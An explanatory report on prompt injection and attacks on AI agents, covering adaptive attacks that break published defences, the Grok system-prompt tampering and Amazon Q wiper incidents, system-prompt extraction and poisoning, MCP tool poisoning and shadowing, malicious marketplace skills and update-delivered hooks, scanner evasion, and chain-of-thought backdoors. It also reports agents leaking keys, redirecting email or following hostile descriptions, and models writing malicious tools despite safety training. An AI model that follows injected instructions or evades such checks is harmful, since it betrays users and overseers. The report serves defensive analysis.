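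CaMeL also can't verify that a value is true. Debenedetti and colleagues had pointed out this gap in 2024 with the example of a hotel listing that makes the model recommend that hotel every time. The user gets bad advice, though none of the tool calls looks wrong. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker who altered the pixels could mislead the agent about what was on the screen, even with the paper's strongest checks in place. With those checks, the models had to process 6.57 times as much text as an undefended agent.

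### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence can do well against AgentDojo's fixed texts and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024 and built AgentDojo so that others could add stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much worse defences can do against adaptive attacks.

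The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, each in a setting similar to that of its original tests. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded and revised the text. Some of these attacks used the model's internal calculations, while others needed only its outputs. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take.

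The adaptive attack succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences use only prompting. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after each tool result. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack got past three of the four filters in over 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario.

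Attackers succeeded more often against one defence, MELON, when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the tool results must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this scheme and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

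The attacks that produced these rates got more feedback than someone attacking by email would. Against the filters, the automated attack received the filter's confidence score after every try, whereas the EchoLeak attacker would only have learned whether anything reached their server. But only one of the four filters is proprietary, so an attacker can run a copy of any of the others and read its scores. The 12 defences also include some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another, since they were evaluated on different tests.

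None of the 12 defenses separates control from data the way CaMeL does, so the study doesn't show whether CaMeL would hold. Five of the study's authors had also helped design CaMeL. The study doesn't rule out training as a defense, because the trained models it broke had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training produced real robustness only when new attacks were generated during the training itself, which is closer to what OpenAI now does.

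Attacks described as "adaptive" can involve very different amounts of effort. Chen and colleagues revised their attack texts in response to the agent's behaviour, which raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% to 47.8%. They then tested the revised texts with AgentDojo's defences switched on. When the user's request was repeated after each tool result, 14.9% of the revised texts still worked, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken the same defence more than 95% of the time. The two studies used different models, but Nasr and colleagues had also tuned their attacks against the defence itself. The tool filter held the success rate to 0.4% for both the original and the revised texts, as one would expect of a defence that removes tools.

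### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who can try again has better odds than the rate for a single attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. At OpenAI's rate of 0.21%, the chance is 19% over 100 attempts and about 50% over 330.

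Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, so repeating it gains little. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula implies. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, Gray Swan's 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and 45% over 100. But attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and the hard ones remain, so the average over 100 attempts should be below 45% unless the attacker is learning.

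Published attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether they are measured per attempt or per scenario. With a 0.41% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. If 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the attacker would almost never succeed.

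An attacker gets more attempts if they don't care which firm pays. A hundred strange invoices to the workshop would make the bookkeeper suspicious, but a fraudster could send one to each of a hundred firms without raising suspicion. If each firm's agent has a 1% chance of paying, the fraudster again has a 63% chance of at least one payment, though the workshop's own risk is still 1%.

A threat model for prompt injection therefore has to specify which text the attacker controls, what they know about the defence, how many attempts they get and whether they can see the results. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* specifies some of these. Its simulated attacker uses strong automated methods but doesn't know the conversation the injection will appear in, so the same text has to extract private information from many conversations.

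AgentDojo leaves out attacks that work through an agent's memory, because each case covers a single task. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the memories of agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash just by interacting with them. In a later session with no shared conversation history, the instructions made the agents choose the wrong tool in at least 97.2% of trials. The planted text only had to express a preference for one tool over another, which is less conspicuous than an order to steal something.

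### Frameworks that carry out the call anyway

If the model follows the attacker's instructions, the outcome depends on the client. Many developers build the client with a framework, which provides ready-made code for running the loop. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe.

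In all three kits, the developer decides which tools or actions the agent has. LangChain and LlamaIndex then run the tool the model names with the arguments it supplies. They may check the format of those arguments, which a fraudster's account number would satisfy, but by default none of the three kits checks whether the particular account or amount is permitted. Stripe's kit also lets the developer limit the powers of the agent's key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model gives it. Stripe's servers may apply further checks, which the audit of public code didn't cover.

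The study demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed malicious call that changed the account receiving a simulated merchant's money. LangChain's default code carried it out. ScopeGate, the study's proposed permission check, blocked the same call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list. It also stopped 48 prepared attempts to get around it and 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was shown the reason for each refusal. These are small tests by the person who designed the check, and an earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because that value never counts as larger than a limit.

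The frameworks leave a check like the workshop's *G* to the developer, who may not know that it is missing. This isn't a flaw in the frameworks in the sense that EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot. The omission matters most for cheap models, which companies that process thousands of emails a day have an obvious reason to choose. Across 27 models in the tests that the study summarises, low-cost models built for high volume attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

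Researchers can also test a permission check without fooling a model. *Bounded Agents* inserts the malicious tool call directly into AgentDojo's loop in 609 cases and observes whether the surrounding code stops it. The result doesn't depend on the skill of the attacker or the model, so it also applies to a malicious call from a hostile provider.

The check still depends on the quality of its rules, and it fails if an email can get the model to alter the supplier records. Rules can also miss a field that has an unexpected name. The permission check in *The Same Zero* looked for fields named "recipient", "to", "account", "target" or "email", but AgentDojo's email tool names its recipient fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". In the banking tests, three of 576 attacks got past that defence, and all three changed the user's password.

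## An altered system prompt

An attack by email succeeds only if the model sets aside its standing instructions (*s* in the loop). An attacker who can rewrite *s* doesn't need the model to do that. In May 2025 someone rewrote the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Two months later an outsider got harmful instructions into a coding assistant that Amazon had released to customers.

### Grok in May 2025

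People on Musk's social network X can question Grok by replying to a post, and Grok answers in public. On Wednesday 14 May, it answered many unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of a campaign of extermination. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) describes one user who asked who was sitting next to Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game and another who asked about a video of a small pig. Both got replies about South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got the same result with a photo from a dog show. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025) reports that she told reporters someone seemed to have "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended.

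Grok had stopped by Wednesday afternoon, and most of the posts had disappeared. Late on Thursday, xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, directing it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI restored the earlier prompt. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the company's statement.

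xAI did not say who made the change, what the new text was or how it got past review. When Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, asked Grok for an explanation, it replied that xAI had told it to treat the claim as real. That may be right, but models also generate false accounts of their own instructions. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who often repeats the claim, but acknowledged that there was no proof.

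Which defences could have helped depends on who made the change. If an employee acted alone, xAI was a victim, and better internal controls are a sensible remedy. If the owner ordered it, xAI was the attacker, and its own review process would not protect anyone.

xAI promised three measures, listed in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The company already had a review process, which whoever made the change had got around. It had also blamed a single employee for an earlier change, in February, that stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation, as The Decoder's *xAI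 reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recalls.

### Amazon Q in July 2025

Amazon Q is an AI assistant for programmers, available as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's build system held an access token with too many permissions. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

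According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the added code would have started Amazon's Q agent on the programmer's machine with a prompt to wipe the machine and delete the owner's cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker said they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much more damage with the same access.

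The planted text was technically a user request, *u*, rather than part of a system prompt. The extension would have opened a new session with it, without the programmer's knowledge. But the attacker had also changed the client, which gave them more power than control of *s* alone. The planted code set the agent to trust every tool and ask for no confirmation, so the attack removed both the honest user and the closest thing to a permission check.

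Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the malicious changes to 13 July and the release containing them to 17 July. Amazon's developers removed the code on 18 July and released a clean version early on 19 July, so the compromised version was current for about 31 hours. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, the day the story reached the press.

The Grok insider needed access that xAI gives to few people, but then had to change only one prompt on the company's servers. The change affected everyone who used the bot on X until the prompt was restored. The Amazon outsider had to find a usable credential and then wait four days for a release. After the release, Amazon could not undo the change by itself, because the code stayed on customers' machines until each customer updated. AWS warned that copies derived from the extension might also contain the code.

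Outsiders can also check much more of the Amazon case than of the Grok case, where almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI. The Amazon repository was public, so Zenity Labs could date the changes and compare the two versions, though it could not find out how the attacker got a change into the main branch.

### Why models obey the system prompt

AI companies train their models to give *s* priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), traced prompt injection and several other attacks to a single weakness: models often gave a stranger's text the same weight as the developer's. The paper proposed ranking the system message first, then the user, then tool results. Under this ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

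"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize higher-ranking instructions, using generated examples of instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For instructions that fit together, the paper split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed them at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For conflicts, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. The paper treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as a conflict. The trained model also resisted jailbreaks better, although the training data contained none. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

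OpenAI's current ranking, with its own rules above the developer's, follows the same principle. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the principle an exact form. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting down from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they have none.

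Each rank narrows the set of permitted responses. If its instructions would leave nothing permitted, the model ignores them.

In the workshop, the developer's rule permits only payments to accounts in the supplier records. A fraudster sends an email ordering a payment to a different account. The model can't obey both, so it drops the email's order and pays the timber merchant. Now suppose that the attacker has rewritten *s* to say that the merchant has changed banks and to give the fraudster's account. The bookkeeper, who has heard of such frauds, asks the agent to pay the merchant at the old account. The model drops this instruction because it conflicts with the higher-ranked *s*. Training that makes the email attack fail more often therefore makes the attack through *s* more reliable.

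*G* would still block that payment, provided the attacker can't edit the client or the supplier records. But an attacker who writes *s* can also stay within *G*'s two rules. A dishonest supplier already in the records could write *s* so that the agent pays each of the supplier's invoices under €5,000 twice and leaves the second payment out of its report to the bookkeeper.

Newer training methods have the same two-sided effect. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat high-priority instructions as a function and low-priority ones as the data that function processes. A model told to translate emails would translate an instruction hidden in one instead of carrying it out. But if an attacker writes the system prompt *s*, the attacker supplies the function, and the model treats whatever the bookkeeper types as data.

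The provider's own rules rank above *s*, which limits what the writer of *s* can make the model do. This limit seems hard to strengthen. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against an attacking model that kept writing new conflicting messages, and GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between developer and user, it sided with the developer 95% of the time, up from 83%. But in conflicts between the developer and OpenAI's system message, the only rank that could restrain a hostile developer, the score stayed at 86%. These results are for one small model.

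Even a perfect score there wouldn't protect the workshop. No platform rule forbids paying a supplier at a new account, because suppliers do change banks. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts an attack as a failure of the hierarchy when it makes the model act against higher-priority instructions. By that standard, a model that follows an altered *s* has not failed, so a test of the hierarchy would give it a perfect score.

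### Reading the prompt and writing it

Many developers try to keep the system prompt *s* secret. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that questions other models about their system prompts, using only the chat access that any customer has. The agent chooses among 28 questioning techniques and favours those that have worked. The paper reports that it succeeded on all 41 commercial models tested, 33 of them with a single direct question.

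That 100% makes extraction look more complete than it was. For most of the models, nobody outside the company knows the true prompt, so the researchers counted an extraction as successful if the model's answers to repeated questions agreed closely enough. They rated only 2% of the extracted prompts as verbatim. Another 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines, which a model might have learned in training without any hidden prompt. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer. The best evidence comes from systems whose prompts are public. For one version of Grok, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.89 out of 1 to the prompt that xAI had published.

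Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helped little. In a test with known prompts on four leading models, the average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Describing the known extraction techniques in the prompt lowered it to 0.587. A developer should therefore assume that users can learn roughly what *s* contains. If the workshop's €5,000 limit is in *s*, a dishonest employee could discover it and tell a fraudster to send smaller invoices, but neither could raise the limit.

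Raising it would require writing access, which is the subject of Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*. Their attacker can edit the system prompt but does not touch the model or know what users will ask. If *s*ᵗ is the original prompt and *s*ᵖ the altered one, they call the change poisoning when there is some non-empty set *X* of user requests for which

*M*(*s*ᵖ, *x*) ≠ *M*(*s*ᵗ, *x*) for every *x* in *X*.

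This definition is too broad because it doesn't require harm or a lack of permission. A developer who improves a prompt also meets it, since the improvement changes some of the answers. In practice, an attack on *s* is hard to tell apart from routine maintenance because both are the same operation and differ only in author and purpose.

Guo and Cai tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models, all of them now old. Plain orders, such as one to lower every score in a rating task, worked in every setting and needed no jailbreak. They also planted worked examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. One set compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as a whole number. That gives the right answer for 9.7 and 9.8, but it makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong. Faulty reasoning worked less reliably than plain orders,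 especially on the smallest reasoning model. Guo and Cai rated each effect as high, partial or absent and gave no success rates, so their tests show that such changes can work but not how often.

### Who can write it

Far fewer people can write the system prompt *s* than can send an email. The developer's staff can if they have the right access. So can someone who steals a credential with excessive permissions, like the one at Amazon, or whoever writes a software library that the developer uses. Tool makers and the API provider can also add text to *s*. Anyone can publish an app with a harmful system prompt, but they then have to attract users.

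Insiders and credential thieves are realistic attackers, since the Grok and Amazon Q incidents happened at large companies with formal release processes. The workshop's developer is a small software company, where one person may be able to change *s* without review. The attacker also gains more than from one successful email, because a single edit affects every customer until someone removes it.

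### What could reveal a change

Review by a second person protects users only if the release system blocks any text that hasn't passed review and the reviewers are honest. xAI already required such review in May 2025, but the requirement didn't prevent an unauthorized change to its system prompt.

Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders look for changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI regularly published its prompts and that Anthropic published those of its Claude apps, though these prompts don't apply to its API. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the three Chinese companies it examined.

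A published prompt may differ from the one in use. On 7 July 2025, less than two months after xAI promised its new measures, an update to the code behind Grok changed its behaviour again, and Grok began posting antisemitic material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed the update. xAI did not suggest an attack. The faulty instructions were active for 16 hours, according to KEYT, even though xAI had promised constant monitoring. One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and he urged it to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

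Outsiders could try to check a published prompt by extracting the real one, but extraction mostly yields a paraphrase, which could easily miss one altered account number. The company can also alter a model's behaviour without changing *s*. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer criticised Musk and Trump as it had before, although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged.

A digital signature would let the workshop's client confirm that *s* is the exact text the developer approved, and refuse to run with any other. That would stop someone who tampers with *s* in storage. It would not have stopped the Amazon attack, because version 1.84.0 was an official release and Amazon's signature would have covered the malicious code. It also doesn't help when a server adds *s* without exposing it to the client, as with a hosted chatbot like Grok.

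Developers can also run a fixed set of requests after each change and compare the answers with earlier ones. Almost any set of everyday questions would have exposed the Grok change. The tests have to run on the version customers will get, since the Amazon attacker arranged for the malicious code to enter only production builds.

Changes that affect few requests are much harder to catch. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attacks. If a change affects half of all requests, ten randomly chosen tests will all miss it about once in a thousand times. If it affects one request in a thousand, a hundred tests will all miss it about 90% of the time. A false account number for the timber merchant affects only that merchant's invoices, so a developer who tests only with invented suppliers will never see it.

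## Tools and skills written by attackers

Even a developer who guards every word it writes in *s* can let in text from strangers, because each tool comes with a description written by its maker. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The client asks a tool maker's server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The model reads each description and, as kayssel explains in *MCP Security*, follows any instructions in it. The descriptions usually sit among the developer's own instructions, so training models to rank the developer's instructions above emails also helps a dishonest tool maker.

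### Poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described this attack and called it tool poisoning. The security company's researchers built a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, an AI programming assistant. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read a configuration file and a private login key on the user's machine and pass their contents to the tool in an extra input field. The agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the stolen key.

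In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so the user sees only calls to the trusted one.

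In the workshop, a VAT calculator from an unknown maker could shadow the payment tool by adding a "rule" that the timber merchant has changed banks. *G* would still block a payment to the new account.

Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. It recommended that clients show users the full descriptions and pin them. A client pins a description by storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) and rejecting the tool if the hash changes. The experiments were demonstrations on one product, and the report gives no success rate.

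### 341 malicious skills

Within a year, criminals were publishing malicious add-ons for agents in bulk. Their main target was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions for the agent, often with a script for it to run. They find skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

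Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, and publishes their names. Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's own. Their documentation looked professional but told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes, and it came in a password-protected archive that automated antivirus scans can't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, files and the contents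 of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

These 335 skills were mainly an attack on people. If the user pasted the command, the agent made no tool call for *G* to block. The model's resistance to prompt injection mattered only if the user left the installation to the agent. Still, a machine that runs an agent is a valuable target, because it often stores credentials for the user's email, calendar and other accounts.

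Only three of the 341 skills carried out the attack in their own code. Two were working search tools for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A hidden command around line 180 of their code gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the agent ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. Koi counts three other skills separately from ClawHavoc, but they also used a fake installer and fetched their Mac malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so the same people were probably behind them.

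Koi does not say how many people installed any of these skills. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which was more than double its earlier count but a smaller share, at under 8%. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks.

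An attacker needed only a week-old account to publish a skill on ClawHub, but then had to get someone to install it.

### What the marketplace changed

ClawHub first let signed-in users report skills, and hid any skill with more than three reports by default. According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced on 7 February that it would check every skill with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus scanners. A language model also reads each skill's instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills judged malicious, adds a warning to suspicious ones and rescans all active skills daily.

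In its announcement, OpenClaw conceded that a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in plain language without triggering a virus signature. ClawHub (2026) notes on its audit pages that its own scanner, ClawScan, only reviews a skill's files and does not run the skill.

In June 2026 a security firm showed how to get around such checks. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the firm published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill had passed every check, the firm changed what was at that address. Pinning the skill's files wouldn't have helped, because the files had not changed.

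Small firms may have to check add-ons themselves, though a ten-person workshop is unlikely to have anyone who can read the code. Anthropic began scanning add-ons for Claude in August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that other customers are told to read the code themselves.

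### Code that doesn't have to persuade the model

Hostile code in a tool runs as soon as the agent calls the tool, even for a legitimate task, whereas a hostile description works only if the model follows it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use hostile code. A tool normally receives only the inputs that the model passes to it, but a tool that runs on the user's machine also inherits the agent's access to files, including the agent's memory and stored passwords.

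MalTool uses a language model to write tools with 13 harmful behaviours. Five attack confidentiality, for example by sending files to an outsider. Four attack integrity, for example by deleting records, and four attack availability, for example by encrypting files. A separate program, the verifier, runs each tool on fake data and accepts it only if the harm occurs.

The verifier also rejects tools that are too similar to earlier ones, since a scanner that recognised one would recognise its copies. It breaks each program into structural fragments, ignoring names and values. If *A*_*f* and *B*_*f* are the numbers of times that fragment *f* appears in programs *A* and *B*, their similarity is

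*J*(*A*, *B*) = Σ_*f* min(*A*_*f*, *B*_*f*) / Σ_*f* max(*A*_*f*, *B*_*f*)

The value is 1 if the programs contain the same fragments, each the same number of times, and 0 if they share none. The verifier rejects anything above 0.7.

Hu and colleagues produced 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. They also inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools, placing it where it runs every time the agent calls the tool. They ran a sample of 130 by hand, and every tool still did its advertised job while also causing the harm. Safety training did not stop GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro from writing working malicious tools, at an average cost of 1.6 to 3.3 cents each.

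The researchers then tested six scanners, separately and together. The combined scanner raises an alarm if any of the six does. The percentages below are averages worked out from the paper's results for each behaviour and each type of harmless tool.

| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Over 99% | 0% |
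| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | Under 1% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner missed only 8% of the altered tools, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories. Its overall accuracy of 81.4% was the best in the study, but flagging every item would have been 86% accurate, because 86% of the test items were malicious. Koi found that 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. In a marketplace with that proportion, only about one in six of the skills flagged by a scanner with these error rates would be malicious.

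VirusTotal can still be useful to ClawHub despite its poor result, because it is good at recognising known malware, and ClawHavoc relied on rented malware and reused the same server. MalTool's code was new and contacted only addresses on the testers' own machine, so there was no known criminal server to recognise. Hu and colleagues also counted only the antivirus verdicts, so their test doesn't cover the language-model analysis that ClawHub also uses. Some of the behaviours are also hard to distinguish from normal work. For example, one test attack only added a row to a database, which many legitimate tools do routinely.

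### Safe when installed, hostile after an update

Scanning a tool before installation can't detect code that its maker adds later. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, using plugins, which are packages that add features to an agent's client. A plugin can include hooks, which are settings that make the client run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as a session starting or a file changing. The client runs the command without the model choosing or seeing it.

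The attacker in this study first publishes a harmless plugin and later adds a hostile hook in an update. The attacker can't force anyone to install the plugin, inject text into the conversation or exploit a bug in the client. In one demonstration, an update to a test plugin added three hooks, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

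The researchers ran 40 attacks on each of 25 combinations of client and model, for a total of 1,000 runs across seven clients. They used fake data and counted a run as successful only if outside checks confirmed the full effect. The attacks succeeded in 770 runs, and no client explicitly blocked one. Success rates ranged from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on a client called Hermes. These rates assume that the user has already installed the plugin and received the update.

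A further test compared hostile code with hostile text. The researchers ran 50 attacks based on poisoned tool descriptions against Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The attacks succeeded 46 times (92%) when the hook ran the harmful command directly and 28 times (56%) when it only inserted the hostile description into the model's context.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model, which the first method bypasses, but that explains only part of it. In 12 of the 50 text attacks, the hook never fired, so the model had nothing to refuse. The model did what the attacker wanted in 74% of the other 38.

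Scanners did poorly at detecting malicious plugins. Microsoft Defender found none of 40, and three scanners together found 21, with no false alarms on 40 harmless plugins. Criminals have also started using updates to add malicious code to skills. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found attackers who copied skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though a download does not mean that anyone lost data.

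### Caution and isolation

A more cautious model defends against hostile descriptions, because they work only through the model, but it does little against hostile code. A model has no reason to avoid a tool that does its job well but also steals passwords, and a hook can run without the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 284 attacks on agents, makes the same distinction. It counts two attacks delivered through the same skill separately if one depends on the model following instructions and the other on code being able to run.

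Limiting what a tool can reach helps against both. The workshop could run its inbox connector in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can reach only certain files and network addresses. If the connector can only read the mailbox and contact the mail server, its code can't steal the payment key or rewrite the permission check *G*. The workshop still needs *G* because the sandbox doesn't keep the connector's description away from the model. *G* checks any payment that the description leads the model to make.

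The hook experiments offer some evidence that isolation helps. Attacks that gave a command extra privileges succeeded 93.5% of the time, averaged across the seven clients, while attacks that set up remote control succeeded 41.7% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to limits on network and file access. They recommend that clients give hooks as few privileges as possible and ask the user to approve each new or changed hook.

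Isolation can't stop a tool from misusing the access it needs for its job. A malicious inbox connector could still change the text of an invoice before passing it to the model. *G* would catch a new account number but not a false amount below €5,000. The limits are also hard to set because, as Hu and colleagues point out, loose rules leave the agent exposed, while strict ones can stop legitimate tools from working.

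There is also less evidence for safeguards in general than the number of proposals suggests. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 in which anyone had tested the safeguard against that attack. Users may also not have switched on the isolation available to them. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, includes a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

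## Laboratory attacks that assume a malicious provider

A sandbox can contain a hostile tool, but the agent's tool calls come from the model, and an attacker may have tampered with that too. Many laboratory attacks of this kind are backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger, *t*, appears. If *M* is the honest model and *M*† is one that pursues the attacker's goal, the backdoored model *M*′ combines the two:

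*M*′(text) = *M*†(text) if the text contains *t*, and *M*(text) otherwise

Here "text" means everything the model receives.

The attackers in four backdoor studies from 2024 and 2025 write prompts for customers, edit system prompts, supply training data or publish models for others to download. None of them is the API provider, though a backdoor seems like an obvious choice for a malicious provider, which controls the model.

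### A false step in the worked examples

Early language models often solved problems better when the prompt included a few worked examples, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, turned such examples into a backdoor. They altered some of them by adding a trigger to the question, an extra step to the reasoning and a wrong answer that follows from that step. For an example with question *q*, reasoning steps *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and answer *a*, the change is

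(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, *a*) → (*q* + *t*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, *x*\*, *a*\*)

In arithmetic problems, the extra step *x*\* multiplied the result by 2.1. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to change its weights. When a later question contains *t*, the model reasons as usual, then adds the false step and gives the wrong answer.

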